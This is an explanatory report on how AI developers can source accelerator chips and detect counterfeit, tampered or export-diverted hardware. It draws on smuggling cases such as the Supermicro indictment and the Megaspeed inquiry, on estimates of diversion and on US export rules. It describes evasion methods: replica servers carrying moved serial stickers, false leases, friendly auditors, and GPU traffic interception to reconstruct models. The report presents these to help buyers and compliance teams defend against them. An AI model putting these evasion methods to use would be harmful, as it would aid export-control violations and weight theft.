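# How AI developers can source chips from verified suppliers and keep out counterfeit and diverted hardware

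## How AI chips reach a developer and what can be wrong with them

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the calculations used in artificial intelligence. The best known are Nvidia's and AMD's data center graphics processing units (GPUs). A frontier AI developer, a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability, needs tens of thousands of them. Whether the developer buys or rents the chips, they usually pass through server makers, distributors or cloud providers first.

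Any company on that path can introduce a problem. The hardware may be fake, worn out or altered, or the seller may have had no legal right to supply it. Illegal supply became a serious concern after 2022, when the US government began restricting exports of the most capable chips to China, which created a market for smugglers. Buyers therefore try to establish a part's provenance, which is its documented history from the maker through every owner since.

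### From designer to data center

Nvidia designs its GPUs and leaves the manufacturing to other companies. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung as the foundries that produce its silicon wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers. A packaging process called CoWoS joins the processor to its memory. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the finished products.

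Up to this point Nvidia generally owns the goods, even while they are in someone else's plant, though exactly when title passes depends on unpublished contracts. The foundry has the history of each batch of wafers, the assembly plant has the test results, and Nvidia has the design files that anyone checking a suspect chip would need for comparison. To change the circuits, an insider at the foundry would have to alter the patterns that print them, which takes rare skill. Substitution is easier at the assembly plant, where a worker could retrieve a failed chip from the scrap bin or fit a cheaper component to a board. Nvidia's list of business risks includes a milder version of this, in which its suppliers, or their own suppliers, change a product before Nvidia has tested and approved the change.

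Ownership of the chips passes from Nvidia to its direct customers at sale. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to the company's accounts, lists these customers as including board makers, server makers, distributors, system integrators, cloud providers and AI developers. Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build the GPUs into complete machines and sell them to data center operators, sometimes through intermediaries, as Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) describes. The server makers add a motherboard, network cards, power supplies and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor that lets administrators control the server remotely. A server maker's records link each machine's serial number to the serial numbers of its GPUs. Its staff are also well placed to swap a component, move a label or load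 altered firmware, the low-level software that runs a device.

After servers leave their maker, many end customers buy them through several integrators and distributors, and each resale brings a new owner and a new invoice. A reseller often knows only its own supplier and its own customer. Serial numbers are not fully reliable either. Some end users in China had reportedly forged the serial numbers of their servers, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA asks Super Micro Computer SMCI to investigate*, which cites The Information. Dishonest insiders may also work at several steps at once. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* reports that a Taiwanese investigation into chip smuggling has drawn in Supermicro employees as well as workers at a distributor and at a data center operator.

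At the data center, the owner keeps an asset register, and technicians have physical access to the machine for as long as it is in service. By this stage, the chip designer has limited knowledge of where its chips are. Nvidia has to estimate how much of its data center revenue from Taiwanese customers, many of them manufacturers that sell onward, traces to end customers in the United States and Europe. Its estimate for fiscal 2026 was 76%. When Nvidia wanted to know whether buyers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, it asked Supermicro and Dell to go and check, according to Fortune.

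### Routes to computing power

A developer can check different things depending on where it joins this chain. The table shows what it can usually check on each route, though individual contracts can allow more or less.

| Route | Who owns the servers | What the developer can check itself | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase from the chip designer or a server maker | The developer | Packaging, serial numbers, boards and firmware on arrival, and the machines in service | Manufacture, assembly and transport |
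| Hyperscale cloud (a very large general provider such as Amazon or Microsoft) | The provider | Performance, and any signed device reports that the provider makes available | Sourcing, repairs and physical custody |
| Neocloud (a provider that specialises in renting out AI accelerators) | The provider or its financiers | The same, plus any site visits or serial lists that the contract allows | Sourcing and custody, often by a young company |
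| Leased site | Usually the developer | The hardware on arrival and in service | The landlord's staff and physical security |
| Own chip design | The developer or its parent company | Design files, test data and the finished machines | The foundry and the packaging plant |

AI developers commonly rent their chips. Nvidia's *Business*, the descriptive part of its annual filing, notes that AI developers build and run models on Nvidia hardware at cloud providers. A developer who rents never sees the chips delivered, and the cloud provider has its own secrets and security concerns. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a three-way "trust dilemma": users want their data kept private, model owners want to protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and operators want protection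 from malicious tenants. Opening a server for inspection may suit one of these parties but worry the other two.

A neocloud's purchasing history matters too. The US Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia customer, over possible chip smuggling, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Malaysia is checking whether the company's local unit sent imported AI chips elsewhere, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. Neither inquiry has produced a public finding, but a tenant of such a provider could still lose capacity during a training run if the authorities seized the machines.

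A developer that designs its own chips knows best what the silicon should contain. Google has done this with its Tensor Processing Units and Amazon with Trainium. Most developers cannot, and must buy from a handful of vendors, which gives them less leverage when they ask for extra checks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) identifies this loss of leverage as a gap in current practice.

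### Three faults that need different checks

Counterfeit hardware is any part whose maker, model, grade, age or condition the seller misrepresents. This includes a used GPU sold as new, even though Nvidia made it. Physical inspection can expose a counterfeit. Thubron's *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090 with laser-etched VRAM* describes a repair technician who put a dead RTX 4090 gaming card under a microscope and found that someone had polished the processor and etched false markings on it. The core resembled that of an older, cheaper card.

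Tampered hardware is genuine hardware whose circuits, board or firmware someone has altered without authorization. Suppose a warehouse worker loads modified firmware onto the baseboard management controller (BMC) of a new server. The invoice is correct, the serial numbers match and every component came from the right factory, so checking the paperwork would not reveal the change, and the buyer would have to examine the firmware itself.

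Diverted hardware is also genuine, but someone has moved it to a place, owner or use that its export authorisation does not allow. In 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which US rules bar from export to China, inside the network of the state-owned operator China Telecom. Lava found them through Nvidia's own monitoring software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Chips like these would pass any test of authenticity, so only evidence about their location and ownership can show that they were diverted.

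### Counterfeits: common in gaming cards, unconfirmed in data centers

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a counterfeit data center GPU. The closest is a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *GPU authenticity*, in which a buyer of two second-hand plug-in H100 cards found that both reported the device ID of the SXM5 version, which has a different physical form. Both cards also had a warranty sticker over one screw, which the buyer did not expect on a factory-sealed unit. No one in the thread established whether the cards were counterfeit, refurbished or just unusual. One respondent suggested running Nvidia's cryptographic identity check, but noted that it would still succeed if someone had unsoldered a real SXM5 chip and somehow got it working on another board.

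There is plenty of evidence of counterfeit gaming cards. Besides the re-etched RTX 4090, repairers and dealers have found other fakes. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes one with a dummy processor soldered in place, and TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* describes another with a plastic chip whose date code implied it was made in 2030. These frauds work on people who buy a broken card cheaply and cannot switch it on first, but a data center would discover a plastic chip the first time it powered up the card.

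Counterfeits could more plausibly enter an AI server through its simpler components. Tom's Hardware's *Police bust chip relabeling ring in Shenzen* describes a group that allegedly sold relabelled chips to other businesses, whose customers could then unknowingly build them into reputable products. The article lists voltage regulators and power transistors as examples of parts at risk, and AI servers contain many of both.

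ERAI, which collects reports of suspect electronic parts, logged 748 in 2025, 29.1% fewer than the year before, even though global chip sales rose by about a quarter. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* offers one possible reason: AI-related parts drove roughly 35% of the growth in sales, and they are harder to counterfeit. But independent distributors and test laboratories filed about four-fifths of the reports and original equipment manufacturers fewer than 1%, so a bad part inside a finished AI server might never be reported. Supermicro was among the brands new to ERAI's list in 2025, but the part involved was not identified. A part that passes electrical testing may still be counterfeit. Akhoundov found that 24% of the suspect counterfeits had passed, twice the share that had failed.

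The main danger from counterfeit or worn hardware is a failed or spoiled training run. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that losing a single node (one server in the cluster) can halt a run of several weeks. Some defective chips keep running but return wrong results, a fault known as silent data corruption. Genuine chips can also be faulty, since many defects escape factory testing, so a failure is poor evidence of fraud.

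### Tampering: serious in theory, thinly documented in the field

Someone who tampers with a server could be trying to steal model weights or sabotage training, which would be worth more to them than the price of a GPU. Whoever controls the baseboard management controller (BMC) can change startup settings, install firmware and decide how the server boots, all beneath the operating system. Malicious firmware survives even if the operating system is reinstalled or the disks are replaced.

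Academic researchers have shown that the accelerators themselves can be attacked. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reviews work on hardware Trojans, which are hidden malicious circuits that could corrupt a model or leak information. It also describes the Hermes attack, in which someone with physical access to a machine reads the unencrypted traffic between GPU and processor and reconstructs the entire model. Guo and Tomlinson warn that nation-states target servers and accelerators to install backdoors, but the supply chain incidents they cite involve software, such as a malicious package that attackers planted among the components of the PyTorch machine learning framework in 2022. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has delivered a tampered accelerator to an AI developer, but this is only weak reassurance because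 a competent tamperer would leave little for the victim to find.

### Diversion: three positions for the developer

Diversion is by far the best documented of the three faults, and what it means for a developer depends on which side of the transaction they are on.

A developer may buy hardware that someone has already moved or obtained illegally. The hardware works, so the harm is mainly legal, though it could also be seized or lose its warranty. Such hardware can originate with a reputable seller. The Wire China describes a buyer who agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 GPUs from Lenovo for around $160 million. Lenovo called it a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified its identity and paperwork. Anyone who bought the GPUs later could have been shown a genuine Lenovo invoice. Ignorance may not be a full defence. Nvidia warns investors that it could face penalties for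 export violations that occurred without its knowledge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, reported about $324 million in penalties across all controlled goods for 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. There appears to be no public record of a US frontier developer buying diverted accelerators, perhaps because smugglers get a better price in China.

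Alternatively, a supplier may acquire hardware for the developer's use and then resell it. The developer loses capacity it was counting on, a rival state may gain it, and investigators will want to know why the developer's name was on the order. The known cases involve other kinds of customer, but the same method would work with a developer's order. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that US prosecutors allege people linked to Supermicro sold about $2.5 billion of servers to OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand. The prosecutors allege that the machines went to China and that their serial number stickers were put on dummy servers. Developers also need to keep watch over their retired machines, which are worth diverting because servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips have tripled in price.

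Finally, the developer may itself be the restricted party, buying through intermediaries. In that case, the supplier's checks are meant to stop the developer. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* cites a report by The Information that Nvidia or its partners lawfully installed and tested servers in Southeast Asia, and that dealers then took them apart, moved them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of this.

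Later technical evidence suggests that the developers used the same chips, but doesn't show how they got them. UnemploymentLabs, a nonprofit research group, examined the published weights of Chinese models for traces of the hardware used to train them. Training starts from random values, which a GPU generates in parallel on its processing cores, and their arrangement depends on the number of cores. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the counts as 132 for Nvidia's Hopper generation and 148 or 152 for the newer, export-restricted Blackwell. The group recreated the starting values for each arrangement and compared them with the weights. Its results agreed with the developers' statements for all 24 models whose hardware was public, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026). Six recent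 models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell.

The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that the link does not establish where the chips were, how the companies gained access or whether anyone broke the law. The caution is warranted because Chinese companies can apparently rent Blackwell chips abroad without breaking US rules, and a rented chip in Malaysia would leave the same fingerprint as a smuggled one in Shanghai.

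Estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China differ widely. US officials believe the number is more than 115,000, Engadget reports, citing Bloomberg. The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) cites a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million through 2025 from the research institute Epoch AI, while UA.News' *Study finds Blackwell traces in Chinese AI models* cites a figure of around 2 million for 2024 and 2025 from the same institute. Nvidia calls diversion "a drop in the bucket" and, based on recent court cases, puts it below half of one percent, with tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries. But half of one percent of 20 million is 100,000 chips. UnemploymentLabs estimated, with low confidence, that DeepSeek's and Moonshot's largest recent models each took thousands of Blackwell GPUs two to three months to train. If that is roughly right, 100,000 chips would be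 enough for several such runs at once.

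## How AI servers were diverted despite supplier checks

Companies that sell restricted AI servers already check their customers. They ask for an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will operate the machines and where. Compliance staff review the order and can put it on hold, and the chip designer sometimes vets the customer too. After delivery, the seller or the US government may visit the site and count the machines.

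Prosecutors' filings from 2025 and 2026 describe attempts, many of them successful, to get past all of these checks. By November 2026 the US had charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but most of the evidence has not been tested in court.

### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution involves servers made by Supermicro. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board and ran business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant. Supermicro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct violated its policies and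 compliance controls.

Prosecutors allege in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The indictment calls this buyer Company-1, and Engadget reports that Bloomberg has identified it as OBON of Bangkok. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

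Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. They have not given a figure for the rest, but the indictment, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), alleges that most of the servers ended up in China.

The check of end-user documents failed first. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user, and Supermicro approved the orders on that basis. Customers supply these documents themselves, so a dishonest customer can enter whatever information the seller requires.

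Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious as the purchases grew, held shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang then allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is said to have arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed auditors' access with Company-1's executives, and helped to produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data center space. If this is right, the compliance team spotted the problem, but a board member with sales to protect got in its way. A customer asking about a server maker's compliance program would therefore learn more from finding out who can overrule a hold than from a description of the procedures.

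Physical inspection was the last check. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers, which Supermicro's auditors came to see in August 2025. Some of the replicas allegedly reappeared when the Commerce Department inspected in December. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker moving labels and serial number stickers onto them beforehand. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the visit, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. It is unclear whether the officer believed them.

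This kind of deception had been reported eight months before the August audit. In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers given notice of an inspection had copied serial numbers from Supermicro servers already in China and attached them to other machines. Matching serial numbers to an invoice was therefore already known to be a weak check, especially when the customer knew the date of the visit. A replica cannot start up, so inspectors would have found the fraud quickly if they had switched on a random sample, but nobody has said publicly whether either team tried this.

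Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, and his sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court had set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026, but it moved to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026), which appears to be the only report of the change.

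Supermicro has said its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. It dismissed several employees after an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The same article names Alibaba as the eventual recipient of the servers, which Alibaba denies.

### Testing an order against the buyer's power supply

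US officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON did not have the data center space its purchases needed, which was around 100 megawatts. Anyone who knows the value of the orders can roughly check the 100-megawatt figure by dividing that value by the price of a server and multiplying by the power each server draws.

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a failed purchase from the same period, an order for 232 servers at $61,788,560, or about $266,000 each. Each server holds eight H100 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* gives power ratings of up to 700 watts for an H200, which matches the H100, and 1,000 watts for the newer B200. Processors, fans and network cards add several kilowatts per server. The table uses assumed values of 10 kilowatts for a complete server of the older type, and 14 kilowatts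 and $400,000 for a B200 server.

| | H100 or H200 servers | B200 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $266,000 | $400,000 |
| Servers for $2.5 billion | about 9,400 | about 6,250 |
| Power for all of them | 94 MW | 88 MW |
| Servers for $510 million | about 1,900 | about 1,275 |
| Power for those | 19 MW | 18 MW |

The mix of models hardly affects the total power draw, because the newer servers cost more and draw more power. Cooling would bring either total to about 100 megawatts or more, which is consistent with the officials' figure.

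The last step of the comparison is less exact because OBON's real capacity is not public. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 could neither store nor use what it was buying. According to Engadget, Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers running, so OBON would have needed a large share of the national total. The three-week batch in spring 2025 is even harder to explain, because the buyer would have had to connect nearly a megawatt of new equipment every day.

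Nvidia rejected the criticism. A spokesperson said that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity for America, not a "red flag", and that startups can use servers as assets to raise money for data center space. This is a fair point about a single order, since young cloud companies do buy chips before their buildings are ready, and a seller that refused them all would lose honest customers. Lawful demand in the region could also account for large shipments. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data center capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). US rules generally allowed such rentals until BIS tightened them in November 2026.

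Nvidia's argument weakens as the orders continue. A startup that has borrowed against its servers needs to earn money from them, and servers left in boxes for months earn nothing and lose value. Yet the August 2025 audit took place at a rented warehouse, after more than a year of purchases. A failed power test would have justified pausing shipments until the buyer could show a working site, even though it would not have proved diversion. Because the alleged scheme included false leases, the seller would have needed to confirm the space directly with the landlord or the electricity company.

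The test works only on big buyers. An order of 232 servers needs about 2.3 megawatts, which many ordinary data centers could supply. Smugglers who split their purchases among several companies would also pass.

### The orders that suppliers refused

The same checks worked on that 232-server order. Days after the Supermicro indictment, US authorities charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to obtain Nvidia-based servers and send them to China through Thailand. CRN matched the model number on the purchase order to a Supermicro machine, so the seller was probably Supermicro again.

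The seller wrote back in January 2024, concerned that the Thai company supposedly placing the order did not appear in the emails and that Zheng's company, which did, was based in China. Employees at the chip maker, which had to vet the order, also had doubts. The seller put the order on hold and refunded the partial payment. In April 2024 English allegedly tried again with a different Thai company, this time asking for 500 H100 GPUs and supplying an end-user certificate.

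In *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, Gerut (2026) also describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers at $170 million, possibly an earlier version of the same deal. One company's compliance controls stopped that order, and the later attempt also failed. Gerut quotes messages in which Kelly allegedly praised another company's convincing website, pitch decks and financial records, and English replied that weeks earlier he had faked his own. Sellers often ask new customers for these documents.

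Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its "due diligence process works well". The process did work here, but the alleged smugglers made it easy by copying a Chinese company into their correspondence, and they had no known ally inside the seller. In the larger case, senior employees allegedly knew what the compliance team would ask for and could help the customer provide it. The refusals are good evidence that vetting stops careless outsiders, but we can learn little from them about whether it can stop insiders.

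Refusal did not lead to quick enforcement either. BIS received an anonymous tip about English's company in early 2024, with screenshots of emails, and the arrests came in March 2026. During those two years, public records contained nothing to warn other suppliers about the group. English and Kelly surrendered, and a court ordered Zheng held without bail. In May, Gerut reported that prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges, although CRN had already described the filing as an indictment. No verdict appears to be public.

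### Domestic sales and false destinations

A smuggler can avoid much of this scrutiny by buying inside the United States, where the seller is not the exporter. Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation run from Houston, produced the first convictions for diverting AI chips. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that they bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina, and that about $50 million worth reached China. This is probably the Lenovo sale that The Wire China described, since the amount, the models and the state fit.

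The main safeguard seems to have been Hsu's written acknowledgement that the chips had to stay in the country unless he had a licence. The warning signs were all in the buyer's background. Hao Global had been inactive for ten years before it started ordering chips in October 2024, and it operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney's description of a shell company with virtually no assets, funded by more than $50 million in wire transfers that traced back to China. Visiting the office and checking who was paying would have revealed most of this.

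Federal authorities charged two other men in related schemes. Fanyue Gong allegedly hired workers to replace Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment from New Jersey warehouses. Benlin Yuan allegedly helped recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and told them not to reveal that the goods were going to China. This is a reason to be suspicious of any inspection report commissioned by the buyer's side. Gong and Yuan were in custody in December 2025, and Hsu's sentencing was due in February 2026. Later outcomes do not appear to be public.

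In a similar case, prosecutors allege that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li set up a fake real estate company in Tampa, Florida, and shipped 400 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs to China through Thailand and Malaysia, Gerut reports. Agents disrupted two further shipments, and the government is seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s. A real estate company has no obvious need for data center GPUs, so a seller could have asked what they were for.

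In Taiwan, prosecutors have indicted nine people associated with Nvidia, Supermicro, the data center operator Chief Telecom and two other companies. The group allegedly used forged documents and shell companies to export 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, declaring Japan as the destination. Tom's Hardware reports that 74 of the servers reached China. As in the Supermicro case, the accused included people inside the supply chain. If someone outside the sales team had called the supposed Japanese site, they might have learned that nobody there was expecting the shipment.

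In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would use the machines. Epoch AI's list of cases attributes about 5,600 H100s to one of the men, Li Ming, and lists about 10,000 more under Aperia, a Singapore cloud company. There seems to be no public verdict.

In the newest US prosecution, one of the largest so far, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui in California in early October 2026 and accused him of sending more than $300 million of Nvidia-based AI servers to China. He faces up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

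### Megaspeed

Unlike the shell companies, Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, ran real data centers and was an official Nvidia cloud partner. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. In November 2026, Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026) took the unusual step of publishing an account of the inquiry while it was still open, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate information.

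According to that account, as The Legal 500 describes it, investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The department has announced no charges. Singapore is separately investigating alleged false declarations about server purchases. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

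The clearest warning sign is that Megaspeed imported many more Nvidia GPUs than Nvidia found at its sites. According to a note in Epoch AI's report, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025, while Nvidia's checks found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 GPUs, or 37%, unaccounted for. They may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. A supplier that compared shipments with installed machines every few months could have asked about the difference while it was still small.

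The "no sell" list may not have stopped deliveries. Tom's Hardware cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips, directly or through third parties, for eight months after the listing. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission. If it did, the government shared in the decision to ship. Otherwise, the list covered a company's name but missed its subsidiary. Other suppliers could not have relied on the list in either case, because Nvidia does not publish it.

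Official lists would not have helped much. Other US agencies reportedly proposed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's public list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods, but Commerce did not act. The New York Times also reported that Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request after Nvidia's general counsel had contacted investigators. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* notes that the reporting did not establish that Nvidia improperly influenced the decision. A developer renting from Megaspeed in the second half of 2025 could have searched every public list and found nothing, even though US agents had already inspected the company. Nvidia now says it will make some overseas data centers use a tool that verifies where their chips are.

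### How much hardware has been diverted

Court cases cover only the smuggling that someone noticed, so researchers have tried to estimate the total. In the most detailed attempt, Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so one B200 counts as more than one. The central estimate for physical chips is lower, at about 466,000, with a range of 211,000 to 1.1 million.

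Epoch AI reached these numbers in two ways. For the first, it added up the allegations in court papers and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most, and nobody knows the true detection rate. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a middle value of 25%, drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any discount for false allegations, 300,000 detected units would imply a total of 375,000 at the high detection rate and 3 million at the low one. This method gave a central estimate of 530,000.

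The other method starts from the black market in China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. It added an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer and arrived at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. It then combined the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the first.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's itemised list of diversion cases, but only one defendant has pleaded guilty in the Supermicro case, and prosecutors have charged nobody in the Megaspeed case. The market method comes largely from an earlier study by the think tank CNAS (2025), which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 (range 20,000 to 800,000). CNAS also found 132 listings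 for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called these data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for its own estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, so the three estimates are not fully independent.

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, models where accelerators go after production and believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. It has not published a chip count, but Tom's Hardware converts the estimate to between 1.5 million and 2.1 million GPUs by dividing by the power rating of a single chip. If the 1.5-gigawatt figure covers complete servers, the assumptions used above for OBON give between 860,000 and 1.2 million GPUs.

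Shanghai Century Litong allegedly helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth $7.5 billion, into China, according to Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation*. This figure is sometimes quoted alongside the national estimates, but it covers a single network. It would equal about half of Epoch AI's central chip count, though the case is not among those Epoch AI listed in April 2026. Some of the chips could overlap with Megaspeed's, since reports link both companies to the same former executive.

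Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on informants or dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although countries often classify the same goods differently. Individually documented purchases add up to far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. These figures cover only a small group of buyers, because private companies do not have to publish their purchases.

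The table lists the check that failed in each of the better-documented cases and the signal available at the time. It omits the Lui and Singapore cases because little is public about what the sellers checked. Apart from Hsu's and Sun's admissions, the entries are based on allegations and press reports.

| Case | Check that failed | Signal available |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro and Company-1 | End-user documents, compliance holds and site audits | Purchases far beyond the buyer's power supply; servers still in a warehouse; senior staff pressing to lift holds |
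| Attempted Thailand purchases | None, as the suppliers refused the orders | Chinese company in the emails and the named buyer absent, both of which the seller noticed |
| Operation Gatekeeper (Hao Global) | Written acknowledgement of the export rules | Ten years of inactivity, a vacant office and payments from China |
| Florida front company | Vetting of the customer | A real estate business with no obvious use for GPUs |
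| Taiwan B300 servers | Declared destination | Probably no genuine customer in Japan |
| Megaspeed | Nvidia's site checks and "no sell" list | 136,000 GPUs imported and about 86,000 found |

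## What export law requires of chip sellers, data centers and developers

In most of these cases the seller could have seen a warning sign before it shipped. Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS issues, a court may treat a company that ignored such a sign as having known about the diversion. The EAR still apply after the hardware leaves the US, so a Malaysian company that resells an Nvidia server to a neighbour has to obey them too.

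The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The rules for AI hardware apply to advanced chips (code 3A090), computers that contain them (4A090) and related products such as servers, whose codes end in ".z". The strictest rules concern restricted companies, meaning those that are headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is. Country Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

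Export law puts most duties on whoever ships or hands over the hardware. Data centers have some duties, and developers who only buy or rent hardware have few, but one prohibition applies to anyone who buys or uses a chip.

### When a company "knows"

Many EAR duties apply only if a company has "knowledge" of a fact, such as where a server is going. Part 772 of the regulations defines knowledge as including both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Investigators can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning more. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) calls this avoidance "self-blinding" and warns companies against it.

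Suppose a broker offers a developer 50 servers at a third below the market price and won't say who owned them before. If the developer buys them without asking further, it has no proof that they were smuggled, but a prosecutor could argue that it was aware of a high probability that they were. The developer would have a much stronger defence if it had paid the normal price to an established distributor and been deceived by good forgeries.

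Some duties apply regardless of what a company knows. A seller that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence breaks the rules even if it believed it didn't need one.

### The prohibition that reaches buyers and users

General Prohibition 10, at 15 CFR 736.2(b)(10), matters most to a developer acquiring hardware. It forbids anyone to buy, finance, store, use, service or dispose of an exported item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. This applies even to someone who had no part in the original violation.

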